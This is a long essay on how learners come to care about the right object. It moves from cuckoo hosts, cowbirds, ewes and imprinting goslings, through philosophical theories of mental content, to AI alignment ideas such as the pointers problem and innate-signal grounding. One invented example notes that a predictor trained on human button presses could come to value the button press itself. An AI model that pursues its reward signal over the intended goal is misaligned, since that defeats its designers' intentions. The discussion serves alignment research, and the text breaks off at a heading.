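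Grim prefers another explanation for the rarity of chick rejection, which he set out earlier in *The evolution of nestling discrimination by hosts of parasitic birds* (2006). A host that is good at rejecting cuckoo eggs rarely meets a cuckoo chick, so it gains little from being able to recognise one. In the invented example, perfect recognition of chicks adds 0.3 of a brood over three seasons. If the bird already threw out nine in ten cuckoo eggs without any loss to itself, perfect recognition would add only 0.03. On this view, chick rejection should evolve mostly in hosts that accept cuckoo eggs, as gerygones do. The two explanations are compatible, since a skill that is rarely useful is even less likely to evolve if acquiring it is dangerous.

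### A password for young cowbirds

Coots can learn from their first chicks with little risk because the first chicks to hatch nearly always include one of their own. More generally, learning from an event is safer if the event seldom occurs without the intended target. Young cowbirds may have such a safeguard.

Brown-headed cowbirds lay their eggs in the nests of more than 100 other species. Most young birds learn to recognize their own species from their parents and siblings, but a cowbird would learn the wrong species this way. In *A password for species recognition in a brood-parasitic bird*, Hauber, Russo and Sherman (2001) proposed that young cowbirds respond to one distinctive signal, a "password", without having to learn it, and that hearing it prompts them to learn other things about the bird that gave it. They suggested the chatter, a call that adult female cowbirds make all year,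 often right after a male's song they like.

Hauber and his co-authors found that six-day-old nestlings begged more often in response to recordings of chatter than to other bird sounds. Two-month-old fledglings approached chatter faster than the calls of other species. These results fit the hypothesis, but they show only that the call attracts young cowbirds, not that it affects what they learn.

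Louder, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2019), in *An Acoustic Password Enhances Auditory Learning in Juvenile Brood Parasitic Cowbirds*, tested whether hearing a cowbird's chatter helps young cowbirds learn a song. They raised male cowbirds by hand, away from adult birds, and played them a canary song for an hour a day over 30 days. Three of the males heard a cowbird's chatter after the song, and the other four heard a dove's coo. They used a canary song because cowbirds raised alone develop a song somewhat like a normal cowbird's, so learning from a cowbird song would have been hard to detect. The males that heard chatter later sang more like the canary, although the resemblance was modest and the two groups overlapped.

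A second experiment used eight young females, which do not sing. Each heard two canary songs for two weeks, one followed by chatter and the other by a coo. The researchers then played each bird one of the songs and measured the activity of six genes in the part of the brain that processes sound. These genes are less active in songbirds when a song is familiar. All six were less active after the song that had come with chatter, four of them significantly so. The females were too young to be tested on their choice of mates.

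These results come from only seven males and eight females and need repeating. Still, they persuaded at least one sceptic. Inside Science's *Birds Raised by Other Species Use 'Password' to Recognize Their Own Kind* (2019) quotes the animal behaviourist David White, who had doubted the hypothesis for nearly two decades and now accepts it. The evidence so far concerns song learning, so the claim that chatter teaches a cowbird what species it belongs to is an extrapolation. Young cowbirds also seem to use their own plumage to judge which birds are like them.

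The safeguard failed in the experiments because a loudspeaker played a canary's song just before the chatter, which led the males to copy it. In the wild, the song that comes before a chatter is usually a cowbird's.

### How birth opens a ewe's bond

A ewe bonds with her lamb by smell. Just after giving birth, she is attracted to birth fluid on any lamb. She licks her newborn clean and learns its individual smell as she does so. According to *Neurophysiological Mechanisms of Cow–Calf Bonding in Buffalo and Other Farm Animals*, this takes two to four hours, after which she rejects every other lamb. As in chicks, a general attraction comes first and learning then narrows it to one individual. In *Amniotic fluid is important for the maintenance of maternal responsiveness*, Poindron, Otal and colleagues (2010) studied ewes that had already been mothers. They removed the fluid from some newborns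 and kept some ewes from touching their lambs for the first four hours. They concluded that the fluid helps keep a ewe interested and helps make her selective.

The physical process of birth makes a ewe ready to learn. In *Importance of progesterone and estrogen priming for the induction of maternal behavior*, Kendrick and Keverne (1991) gave hormones to ewes whose ovaries they had removed. Two days of oestrogen did not make the ewes more maternal or less aggressive towards lambs. But after five minutes of mechanical pressure on the vagina and cervix, which imitates the passage of a lamb, experienced ewes on oestrogen began to make the low bleats of a mother. *The Role of Oxytocin in Domestic Animal's Maternal Care* links the bonding period after birth mainly to the hormone oxytocin. A flock has many lambs at lambing time, but the wet one beside a ewe that has just given birth is very likely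 hers.

To get a ewe to adopt an orphan lamb, shepherds can imitate the events of birth. In wet adoption, they rub the orphan with the birth fluids of the ewe's own newborn. NADIS's *Lambing Part 6 Fostering, Docking and Castration*, a veterinary guide, calls this the most successful method if it is done before the ewe has licked her own lamb. Shepherds can also press on the ewe's cervix by hand to simulate a second birth. eXtension's *A Biological Trick for Fostering Lambs and Kids* advises doing this within about a day of the real birth.

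Birth fluid and pressure on the cervix prepare a ewe to bond with a new lamb, but an older method relies on the bond she has already formed with her own. If her lamb has died, the shepherd can skin it and dress an orphan in the pelt, so that the orphan carries the smell she has learned. Kate Hovers, a sheep vet quoted in Farmers Weekly's *How to successfully wet-adopt a lamb*, finds that this tends to work better than wet adoption in hill sheep.

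Ewes can accept a strange lamb even after the usual period for bonding has closed. Experimenters offered strange lambs to 39 ewes that had given birth two to seven days earlier and were already rearing their own lamb. Without intervention, only 10% of the ewes accepted the strange lamb. Applying pressure to the ewe's cervix raised acceptance to 60%, and putting the lamb in a jacket soaked in birth fluid raised it to 100%. Using both gave 80%, but each group had only about ten ewes, so the difference between 80% and 100% is about two animals.

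Some shepherds restrain the ewe so that she cannot drive the lamb away. Oregon State University Extension's *How to get ewes to adopt orphan lambs* gives a success rate of about 70%. A ewe can therefore accept a strange lamb without a staged birth, but this takes four days on average, while she bonds with her own newborn within a few hours.

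## What it means for care to have the wrong object

A ewe that adopts an orphan dressed in her dead lamb's skin has apparently mistaken the orphan for her own lamb. The error is less clear when a gosling hatches in front of a moving boot and follows it from then on. The gosling may care about its mother and have mistaken the boot for her. Or it may care about the boot itself, in which case following the boot is no mistake, and the fault lies in how the gosling came to care about it.

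A gosling that follows a boot may have mistaken it for its mother, or it may care about the boot itself. Both descriptions fit everything the gosling does as long as it meets nothing but the boot, but they differ in what would stop it following the boot. A learner that has mistaken the boot for its mother needs information, and should go to her once it can tell them apart, whereas a learner that cares about the boot could know everything about boots and geese and still follow it. Lorenz's hand-reared greylags ignored other geese on land and water. They behaved more as if they cared about people than as if they had mistaken people for geese, although nobody could test this by explaining the difference to them.

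In philosophy, the *content* of a mental state is what the state is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that a belief can be true or false, and a desire satisfied or unsatisfied, only because each has a particular content. Many philosophers add that a state cannot represent something unless it can also misrepresent it. A theory of what care is about should therefore allow that care can have the wrong object. Philosophers developed most theories of content for beliefs and perceptions, so applying them to a gosling's care takes extra steps.

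### Descriptions, causes, functions and rewards

On a *descriptive* view, learning leaves behind a description of the object, such as its size, colour and way of moving, and care is about whatever fits that description. Anything else that fits will therefore do as well as the original, and the learner stops caring about a thing that no longer fits. The philosopher Ruth Millikan points out in *Thoughts of Real Kinds* that on the classical version of this view, which concerns kinds such as dogs, thinking of dogs requires already being able to judge that some individual has certain properties. It is doubtful that a gosling can make such judgments, though a defender could reply that a visual filter tuned to a few features is description enough.

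On a *causal* view, care is about the individual that caused the learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses the philosopher Dennis Stampe's example of a photograph of one of two identical twins, Judy and Trudy. The photograph resembles both women equally, but it is of Judy because she played the right part in producing it. It would still be of her even if it were so bad that it looked nothing like her. Similarly, a gosling's memory would be of the goose that stood over it after it hatched, even if another goose matched the memory better. But the goose affected the memory only through an image on the gosling's retina, and that image is also a cause, so a defender of this view has to explain why the gosling's care is about the goose rather than the image.

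On a *functional* view, the relevant history is usually much longer. A mechanism has a function if natural selection or some similar process preserved it because of what it did. A damaged gland still has the function of secreting a hormone it can no longer secrete, so a mechanism can fail to do what it is for. Functional theories use the possibility of such failures to explain error.

Fred Dretske proposed that a state is about whatever it has the function of indicating, but he found a case where that function is unclear. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone holding a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. The bacteria have then misrepresented their surroundings if the magnets' function is to indicate such sediment, but the magnets have worked perfectly if their function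 is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. A gosling attached to a boot presents roughly the same problem.

Millikan and Karen Neander disagree about such cases. Their standard example is a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Millikan thinks that what the frog's visual signal is about depends on the system that uses it. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive only when it got them food, so the signal is about food. Neander thinks it depends on what the visual system responds to. That system cannot detect nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had, so the signal is about small, dark, moving things. A frog that snaps at such a thing when it is not food makes an error on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's. By the same reasoning, Millikan's theory suggests that a gosling's following is about a protective parent.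 Neander's theory covers only sensory representations, and it suggests that the gosling sees the boot accurately.

David Papineau's theory is the closest to a theory of care because it deals with desires directly. He holds that a desire is about the effect for which some past process favoured it. That process can be natural selection or individual learning, and in the case of learning, the desire is about whatever rewarded the learner. The two processes can give a desire different objects, as with the gosling and the boot. Natural selection favoured following because it kept goslings near a parent, but if the sight of the boot was rewarding, learning favoured following because it kept the boot in view. Critics have asked how the theory could apply to a desire for sunny weather, since that desire has never caused sunny weather.

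Imprinting raises a further problem for functional views, because selection cannot have prepared a gosling to follow one particular goose. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, defends Millikan's solution to such problems. In her example, a chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever the chameleon is sitting on, so when it sits on a leaf, its skin acquires the more specific function of turning green. A learning mechanism could likewise have the function of forming a memory of whatever stands in a certain relation to the learner, and the memory would then be about that thing. If the gosling's mechanism has the function of forming a memory of its parent, it has misfired when the gosling imprints on the boot, but it has worked correctly if its function is to form a memory of the first conspicuous thing that moves.

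Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014) instead asks what makes a state a desire. They argue that to want something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward. This means that perceiving or thinking that the thing has come about contributes to the brain signal that drives learning from reward. Action and pleasure are typical effects of wanting but do not define it. This account suits imprinted ducklings, which will peck a key to bring the object they imprinted on into view. One objection is that a person whose reward learning had stopped working might still want their child to be safe.

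Even if the account is right, it leaves open whether the gosling wants its mother or the boot. The gosling's reward system responds to a representation, and the gosling wants whatever that representation is about. Arpaly and Schroeder therefore also need a theory of what determines a representation's content. Schroeder has defended one that appeals to functions but does not base them on past selection.

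### Mother, or mother or boot

Suppose a gosling has spent three days with its mother and has never seen a boot. Its experience fits equally well with having learned to follow its mother or having learned to follow anything that is either its mother or a boot, and more time with the mother alone would not show which. If it then follows a passing boot, it has made a mistake if it cares about its mother, but not if it cares about "mother or boot".

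The *disjunction problem*, whose best-known form comes from a 1984 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, defeats the simplest causal theory, on which a state is about whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. On this theory, since a fox can cause her thought, the thought is partly about foxes. Its content becomes "a cat or a small fox", which makes the thought true, and the same reasoning makes every other apparent mistake correct.

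Stampe's remedy was to count only causes that operate under normal conditions. In good light and at close range, people do not confuse foxes with dogs, so the content of "dog" excludes foxes. But even in perfect light, a dog causes an image on the retina, and the image causes the thought, so normal conditions do not explain why the thought is about the dog and not the image. Imprinting adds another difficulty, because the normal conditions for a gosling's first day include a mother, and a gosling that met a boot instead never experienced those conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have not agreed on how to separate the causes that fix a state's content from those that do not.

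Functional theories face a version of the problem too. Suppose a pond's flies are its only small, dark, moving things. Snapping at flies would help a frog there as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so the history of selection seems to fit both descriptions. Neander can still choose between them by what the frog's eye responds to, and Millikan by what made snapping useful, but they choose differently. The philosopher Daniel Dennett sees no harm in leaving the content of such simple states indeterminate.

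An experimenter can find out which things a gosling will follow by showing it various objects, such as a boot. The result depends on how the gosling's brain generalises from what it has seen. These tests cannot show which things it is *right* to follow, because the gosling's behaviour does not supply a standard of correctness. Saying what a machine ought to value raises a related difficulty, which the AI researcher John Wentworth calls the pointers problem.

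### The theories on four cases

Four cases show how the theories differ. In the first, a gosling has imprinted on a boot and follows it. In the other three, a gosling has imprinted on its mother. In the second case it follows her identical twin, in the third it follows an exact physical copy of her made by a machine, and in the fourth it runs away from her because an injury and a moult have changed her looks. The table shows whether each theory implies that the gosling is making a mistake.

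| Theory | Follows the boot | Follows the twin | Follows the copy | Runs from the changed mother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive (appearance only) | No | No | No | No |
| Causal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Functional, based on use (Millikan) | Yes | Depends on the function | Depends on the function | Yes |
| Functional, based on detection (Neander) | No | No | No | No |

Arpaly and Schroeder's account has no row because its answers depend on the theory of content that goes with it.

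If the description covers only appearance, a descriptive theorist cannot find a mistake in any of the four cases. The obvious improvement is to add history. "The goose that led me from the nest" fits the mother however she looks, and does not fit her twin or her copy. But storing that description requires representing oneself and one's own past, which is plausible for a person but doubtful for a gosling.

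The causal view matches most people's intuitions about the twin and the changed mother, but the boot is a problem for it. If care is always about whatever caused the learning, a bird can never learn to care about the wrong object, so misdirected attachment in Lorenz's sense would not involve any error. A causal theorist can accept this and say that the gosling's care is about the boot, but that a gosling ought not to care about boots. The theorist then has to explain why it ought not to, which the causal view does not do.

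Millikan's theory explains why following the boot is a mistake, but what it implies about the twin and the copy depends on what following evolved to do. An exact copy of the mother would have her maternal responses and protect the gosling as well as she did. A twin has the mother's genes but has not bonded with this brood and might drive the gosling off. If following evolved to keep the gosling near a willing protector, the copy is as good an object as the mother, but the twin may not be. If it evolved to keep the gosling near the individual that hatched it, following either one is a mistake.

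Paul Pietroski raised a sharper objection to Millikan with an imaginary species, the kimu. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that they enjoy and that red things cause. These kimu climb the nearest hill each morning to see something red, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps them away from the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the brain state is about places free of snorf. Pietroski thinks it is obviously about red, because if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, these kimu would eagerly go to it.

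Millikan accepts the consequence, replying that what causes a representation need not be what it represents, since a tortoise cannot see that a plant is nutritious. The flag, however, separates two things that used to go together, as Lorenz did when he walked past his gosling and the turkey. It shows that the target of the kimu's care is red. Millikan's theory uses evolutionary function to identify the intended target. Both facts about the kimu matter, and much of the dispute is over which of them the word "about" should express.

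Copying the learner instead of the mother creates a problem for any theory that relies on history. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical double of himself formed by coincidence. A duplicate gosling formed in the same way would follow the mother goose as eagerly as the original. But she did not cause its memory, and it has no ancestors to give its brain a function. On the causal view and on standard functional views, its care would not be about anything. Some functional theorists, including Millikan, reply that intuitions about such a creature are no better guide to the nature of thought than early intuitions about water were to its chemistry. Others base functions on what a mechanism does for an animal now.

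### What chicks and ducklings store

Experiments can show which objects a bird treats as matching the one it remembers, though they cannot settle which theory of content is correct. If a duckling stored only a picture of its object, entirely new objects should all be equally unfamiliar to it. Martinho and Kacelnik (2016), in *Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of "same or different"*, tested this by imprinting newly hatched mallards on pairs of objects. Some ducklings saw two identical objects and others saw two that differed in shape or colour. According to the summary in Wright and Kelly (2017), *Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning*, the pair moved around a circular arena for 25 minutes, the duckling spent half an hour in the dark, and it then had ten minutes to follow either of two new pairs. A duckling that had imprinted on two spheres, for example,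 might choose between a pair of pyramids and a pair made up of a cube and a cuboid.

Most ducklings followed the pair whose members were related in the same way as the objects they had imprinted on. Life Lines' *Study suggests ducklings understand same vs different* (2016) reports that 32 of 47 did so for shape and 45 of 66 for colour, 68% in each case. A general liking for matched pairs cannot explain the result, because ducklings that had imprinted on unlike objects did equally well. By comparison, monkeys and pigeons needed 3,000 to 4,000 rewarded trials to learn even the first set of pictures in a similar task. However, in *Comment on "Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of 'same or different'"*, Hupé (2017) argued that a more robust statistical analysis calls the duckling study's conclusions into question.

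If the result holds, a duckling's stored description can be abstract enough to fit things that look nothing like the original. Martinho explains in the University of Oxford's *Bird-brained?* that this would be useful because a duck changes shape as she spreads her wings or sits half under water, and ducklings with only a visual "snapshot" of her would lose her. The experiment does not show that a duckling comes to care about sameness itself, because each duckling chose between two unfamiliar pairs and might well have left either of them for the pair it knew.

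Chicks deal with a mother's changing appearance partly by linking views they see close together in time. McCabe's 2019 review describes an experiment in which chicks saw two visual stimuli alternately. For some chicks, each stimulus appeared for seven seconds at a time, with eight-second gaps. For others, it appeared for half an hour at a time, with half-hour gaps. Total exposure was the same. The chicks then had to learn that only one of the stimuli led to food, and those that had seen rapid alternation learned more slowly. The same thing happened with two views of a model jungle fowl when the reward was gentle heat.

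Grouping is a likelier explanation for the slower learning than familiarity alone. In a study covered in McCabe's 2026 review, chicks that had grown up with a pattern on their pen walls learned faster than other chicks to tell it from a new one. The slower chicks had more likely grouped the two sights, as chicks tend to do with views that appear in quick succession. A chick that groups a hen's front with her back will follow either. This grouping is close to what Millikan means by a concept. In *With Enemies Like These, I Don't Need Friends*, she says that having a concept of a thing is being able to recognise it again as the same thing, so that one can use what one has learned about it.

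Closeness in time is only a proxy for being the same individual. In the experiments with artificial stimuli, the chicks grouped two different things and so in effect learned a disjunction, "A or B". The disjunction problem therefore also arises outside philosophers' examples. If a hen and a boot alternated every few seconds in front of a newly hatched chick, the chick might learn "mother or boot". Following the boot would then fit its memory, and a causal theorist would have to accept that the boot helped cause the learning.

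### Originals and copies

Nothing in these experiments suggests that a chick would refuse an exact copy of its mother, but some children refuse copies of objects they are attached to. In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom compared favourite toys with attachment objects, the soft toys and blankets that some children take to bed every night. They showed children aged three to six a machine that seemed to copy anything placed in it. The machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and a hidden accomplice supplied the replicas. The children were less likely to accept a copy of an attachment object than a copy of a favourite toy. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, a quarter refused to have the attachment object copied, and most of the others wanted the original back.

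The comparison with favourite toys makes it less likely that the children simply distrusted the machine, though they had more to lose if it damaged the toy they slept with. *Cognitive Metaphysics*, a philosophical paper, takes the result to mean that a child cares about a particular object more than about the bundle of properties that make it up. The result does count against the view that children care only about how the toy looks and feels, but the paper's interpretation goes a little too far. Having been slept with every night is also a property, and only the original toy has it. To separate care for this very object from care for an object with this history, an experimenter would need either the original without its history or a different object with the same history.

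The children may also have doubted that the copy was perfect, in which case they could have preferred the original for its properties. Hood and Bloom suggest that young children believe in an invisible property, or essence, that no machine can copy. In a second experiment, six-year-olds valued a metal goblet above its copy when it had supposedly belonged to the Queen, but not when it was special only for its silver. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, five- and six-year-olds saw a machine apparently duplicate a live hamster, and thought that its physical properties had carried over more than its memories.

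Beliefs about what an owner leaves behind in an object seem to vary between cultures. *Individualism and the Extended-Self* compared about sixty adults in the United States and India. The Americans rated a celebrity's sweater far above an identical duplicate (78.5 against 28.6 on average), while the difference among the Indians was small and unreliable (59.9 against 49.1). Both groups valued a real dinosaur bone and a real moon rock well above copies, so valuing originals does not depend entirely on believing that people leave traces of themselves in things.

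Philosophers have a parallel argument about love. If a woman loves her husband for his wit and kindness, a duplicate of him should do just as well, and a wittier and kinder man should do better. Most people find both conclusions absurd. Niko Kolodny explains why in *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003), arguing that the reason for love is the relationship, not the person's qualities. The duplicate has never shared a life with her. One objection is that this makes the relationship, rather than the husband, the object of her love, although Kolodny holds that love values both.

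In *Love and History* (2010), Christopher Grau defends the idea that a loved person is irreplaceable. He builds on Robert Kraut's comparison between love and proper names. The name "Judy" keeps referring to Judy however much she changes, and it does not transfer to her twin. If love works the same way, someone's qualities may explain how love for them began without determining whom the love is about. The causal view treats a gosling's memory similarly. Kolodny is mainly concerned with what makes love appropriate, while the comparison with names concerns whom love is about, so a philosopher could accept both. Only the second question applies to goslings, because they do not follow their mothers for reasons they could weigh.

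A woman who unknowingly lives with her husband's duplicate behaves as she would with her husband. Until she believes that he is a duplicate, her behaviour cannot show whether she would accept a replacement. Hood and Bloom used a conjuring trick to give children such a belief, but nobody can give a gosling that belief.

### Three standards of error

The intended target of care is usually defined by evolutionary function for a gosling or a cuckoo's host, and by the designer's intention for a trained agent. These standards conflict when a shepherd gets a ewe to adopt an orphan by dressing it in her dead lamb's skin. Her care succeeds by the shepherd's intention but is an error by evolutionary function. A third standard is the learner's own informed judgement, meaning what it would still care about if it knew the relevant facts and thought them through. The philosopher Peter Railton similarly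 defined a person's good as what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual person to want.

Whether care has the wrong object can depend on whether the standard is its evolutionary function or the carer's own informed judgement. If parental care evolved because it helped people's own offspring survive, adoptive parents' love has the wrong object by the first standard. But adoptive parents know that the child is not their genetic offspring, and they don't consider their love misdirected.

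All three standards apply to a variation on a real case. A girl in Bristol called Laurel lost a toy named Mouse in a park. A stranger showed their mother a picture of it, and she knitted a replacement. Laurel was delighted but noticed the difference, and never became as attached to it. Suppose instead that her parents had secretly put a perfect copy in her bed, hoping she would love it as she had loved Mouse, and she did.

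If childhood attachment evolved to keep children close to someone who can protect them, both toys are the wrong object, because neither can protect her. The copy is the right object by her parents' standard, since they intend her to love it. She would probably disagree if she knew it was a copy, since most of the children in Hood and Bloom's study wanted the original back. But she might well have kept loving the original Mouse even after learning everything about it.

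Informed judgement can also change with time. If Laurel learned of the switch on the first morning, she would probably want Mouse back, but if she learned of it after five years, she might prefer to keep the copy, because by then she would have slept with it for most of her life. In that case she would endorse care that she would have rejected at the start, partly because she had gone on having it.

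## How an innate signal can attach to a learned concept

A gosling hatches with no memory of any goose. The neural activity that represents its mother develops afterwards, from what the gosling happens to see and hear. Genes can build a simple filter that responds to large moving things, as well as the machinery for following, but they cannot wire that machinery directly to the concept "mother" because it isn't fixed in advance which neurons will represent it.

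Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for what it can teach about AI safety, describes an artificial version of the problem in a discussion under his post *Is RL involved in sensory processing?* His example is a twelve-layer image-recognition network whose connections are still random. Without labelled examples, it is impossible to tell from the tenth layer whether there is a person in the picture, because training has not yet determined what any unit in that layer will respond to.

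In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner (2022) infers that genes cannot directly specify a circuit that detects, say, when someone is thinking about seeking power. Genes shape an adult brain about as indirectly as a programmer shapes a trained network, through the learning rule and the data, and the programmer still does not know which activity in the network represents trees. Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI and the brain, points out in his discussion with Byrnes that neurons with related roles sit close together in the cortex, so genes can at least indicate a neighbourhood. That neighbourhood would still contain a great many neurons.

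### The pointers problem

A programmer who wants a machine to care about something has a further difficulty, because the programmer's own concept of it is also learned, and the machine may not share it. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that people mostly value *hidden variables*, things that a mind infers and never observes directly. The eye receives light, and the mind infers trees, cars and other people's happiness. Someone who wants a stranger to be happy would not be satisfied if the stranger only looked happy. People can even care about the happiness of strangers they will never hear of, without having any estimate of how happy those strangers are.

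Any other agent that is to serve these values has to find out what the hidden variables correspond to in the world or in its own model of the world. Wentworth calls this the *pointers problem*. Some variables correspond to real things, such as trees. Trees recur in many places, and an observer who examines one learns something about the rest, so even an alien would probably notice the pattern. Other variables correspond to nothing real, as when a person cares about the happiness of ghosts. The agent must then either adopt the person's model of the world, including its mistakes, or use a more accurate model in which the thing the person values may not appear.

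Learning from people's stated preferences does not solve the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and learns from their rankings. People rank a world low if its pictures show mass graves, but they overlook killings that no picture shows. The AI could conclude that people want massacres kept out of the news rather than prevented.

Abram Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) uses depression as a less exotic example than ghosts. People speak of depression as one hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. A machine that modelled all the symptoms and their links might have no variable for depression, even though its model was more accurate than its users'. Wentworth would look for the best translation between the two models. Demski doubts that a good translation always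 exists, and proposes relying on the users' own beliefs about which estimates are accurate. A patient can trust a psychiatrist's estimate of how depressed she is over her own without understanding the psychiatrist's theory, and people could come to trust a machine's estimates in the same way.

An innate detector cannot make that kind of judgement, because it has no model of the world to translate from and can only fire or not fire. The gosling's model may also lack a variable for "parent", which is what natural selection favoured following, though it could well have one for "that large grey goose".

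### Byrnes's imprinting circuit

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes sketches how a detector like this could still work. His circuit has two parts. One is a crude, genetically specified image processor, which he places in the optic tectum, a visual region of a bird's midbrain. The other is a learned predictor that takes in the gosling's visual input and outputs a single score for "mommy".

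The predictor starts out untrained. During a window that Byrnes puts at 13 to 16 hours after hatching, the image processor sends the predictor a label whenever it detects something that meets its loose criteria for a mother. The label marks the current scene as one that should score high, and the predictor's connections change until it gives the scene a high score. When the window closes, the labels stop and the predictor never changes again. From then on it responds to whatever looks like the object it learned.

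The predictor's score travels back to the innate part of the brain, where it contributes to the gosling's reward. This rewards the gosling for being near the object, looking at it, and planning to get near it. Genes can arrange this because they specify the connection that carries the score. They don't have to specify which neurons represent the mother, because the predictor learns to compute its score from those neurons and sends it to a fixed place.

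Byrnes explains in the earlier post why the circuit keeps the label separate from the reward. If reward trained the predictor, and a high score brought reward, the easiest way to get more reward would be to score everything high, and the gosling would see its mother wherever it looked. Labels from a separate detector prevent this because they do not depend on what would be pleasant to see.

Byrnes presents the sketch as practice in thinking about such algorithms. He finds it plausible but says he has not read the literature closely, and he calls his remarks on geese "casual speculation". Some details look wrong. His window is much narrower than the several days typical for imprinting. The detector that supplies the labels cannot simply be the chick's predisposition for heads and necks, because chicks also imprint on red boxes. One reader of the post recalled studies by the ethologist Eckhard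 Hess in which young birds imprinted more strongly the more they had run after the object. A purely visual circuit gives no reason to expect this, though a signal for effort would be easy to add.

### Cannell's proxy matching

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Cannell proposes that evolution faced this problem as soon as brains began to learn their own concepts, and that it found a general solution, *correlation-guided proxy matching*. An older part of the brain contains a simple innate circuit that roughly approximates some concept. A newer part, which learns by predicting its input, eventually forms a much better version of the same concept during development. While both are active, they tend to fire at the same time. The brain can use this correlation to find the learned circuit and connect it to the innate behaviour.

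The innate circuit can be very poor at recognising faces, as long as its output matches the learned face circuit's more often than any other learned circuit's. Cannell compares a newborn's face detector to a detector for smiley faces. Byrnes writes in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022) that the human version seems to respond to three dark blobs in a rough triangle.

Cannell and Byrnes differ most clearly over what happens after the connection forms. In Byrnes's sketch, the predictor keeps whatever it learned during the window, whereas in Cannell's, the innate behaviour keeps benefiting as the learned concept improves. For example, a gosling that first recognised its mother only from the front would, without any new labels, also follow her when it saw her from behind, once its concept of her included her back.

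Cannell also applies the idea far beyond imprinting. He suggests that sexual attraction starts from crude detectors for human shapes and symmetry. For jealousy, he suggests that attraction first attaches to a particular person, and that signs of interest such as smiles, gaze and touch then help the brain find the concept of that person being drawn to someone else. As evidence he points to characteristic errors, including birds that imprint on the wrong thing and attraction to pictures of people. Proxy matching predicts those errors, but so does almost any theory in which a crude cue starts the learning.

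Byrnes and Cannell came close to agreeing on a mechanism. Byrnes proposed that the innate detector sends its signal to part of the amygdala, a region deep in the forebrain, where it serves as the training label for a learned model that takes mostly high-level visual information as input. The detector's signal and the model's output then both go to the neurons that trigger innate reactions. Byrnes added that, optionally, the model could stop updating early in life and the detector could lose influence as the animal grows up. Cannell thought the second feature was essential, because an adult no longer needs the crude detector once it has a better one, and an animal that kept relying on the crude one would keep being fooled by things that resemble its target.

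### What the labels select

In an invented example, a gosling's detector either fires or does not fire at each of 100 moments on its first day. The mother is in view for 60 of those moments. The detector fires in 57 of them and does not fire in the other three, when she is asleep with her head under her wing. It also fires twice at a swinging boot while she is away. Its firing therefore matches "mother" 95 times. It matches "siblings" 60 times, which is hardly better than chance, since always predicting that the detector fires would be right 59 times. It matches "whatever sets off the detector" all 100 times.

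Training that only reduces mistakes will select the last of these concepts, the one that always agrees with the labels. "Mother" disagrees with the labels at five moments, and training treats these as the predictor's errors even though the detector was wrong. Correcting them would lead the gosling to follow boots and to ignore its mother when she slept. If a person supplied the labels by pressing a button, the concept that always agreed with them would be the pressing of the button.

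Something other than accuracy must lead the predictor to "mother". It could be a limited stock of concepts. In the mechanism that Byrnes and Cannell discussed, the detector works from nearly raw images, while the predictor receives high-level visual information. The predictor's inputs may therefore contain nothing that matches the detector exactly, and "mother" would be the best concept available. But a flexible predictor could combine its concepts into a match, such as "mother with her head up, or a swinging boot", so the limit must also apply to how it combines them. Byrnes guesses, without much confidence, that the amygdala's model has only about two layers, which would somewhat restrict the combinations it could form.

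A preference for simplicity could also attach the innate signal to a learned concept. Suppose "mother" already exists as a single unit in the gosling's model, so the predictor needs only one link to read it, while reproducing the detector's quirks takes twelve. Suppose also that the predictor is penalized one point for each mistake and one for each link, and that the rates of agreement stay the same as training goes on.

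| Concept | Agreement with the detector | Links needed | Penalty after 100 moments | Penalty after 300 moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 95% | 1 | 6 | 16 |
| Siblings | 60% | 1 | 41 | 121 |
| Whatever sets off the detector | 100% | 12 | 12 | 12 |

After 100 moments, "mother" has the lowest penalty. After 300, the detector's own concept has a lower penalty than "mother", because the penalty for mistakes keeps growing while the penalty for extra links stays fixed. After *n* moments, the penalty is 0.05*n* + 1 for "mother" and 12 for the detector's concept. The two are equal at 220 moments, so a preference for simplicity favors the right concept only until then.

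This is why a short window can be useful. Suppose that the moments are independent and that the window closes after ten. There is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that "mother" has not yet disagreed with the detector, and about a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) that "siblings" has not. Stopping early can therefore rule out the bad candidates before the data start to count against the near-perfect one. Real moments are not independent, since a gosling may stare at the same boot for an hour, so a very short window is riskier than these figures suggest.

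The argument depends heavily on the assumption about links. A crude detector is simple, and if the gosling's model already had a unit for "dark blob on a stalk" that matched the detector exactly, that concept would need only one link, make no errors and be selected at once. Wentworth's idea of a *natural abstraction*, from *Alignment By Default* (2020), gives some reason to think the model lacks such a unit. A natural abstraction summarises everything about a thing that matters to other things far away from it. The shape of a tree can be part of this summary, but the exact positions of its molecules cannot, because noise wipes out their effects. A gosling's mother predicts where warmth, calls and siblings will be, so a brain that learns by prediction is likely to form a concept of her. The exact set of images that activates a filter in the midbrain predicts very little else. "Mother" is therefore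 more likely to have a ready-made unit, although nobody has measured how many links either concept would need in a real gosling.

### Who writes the detector

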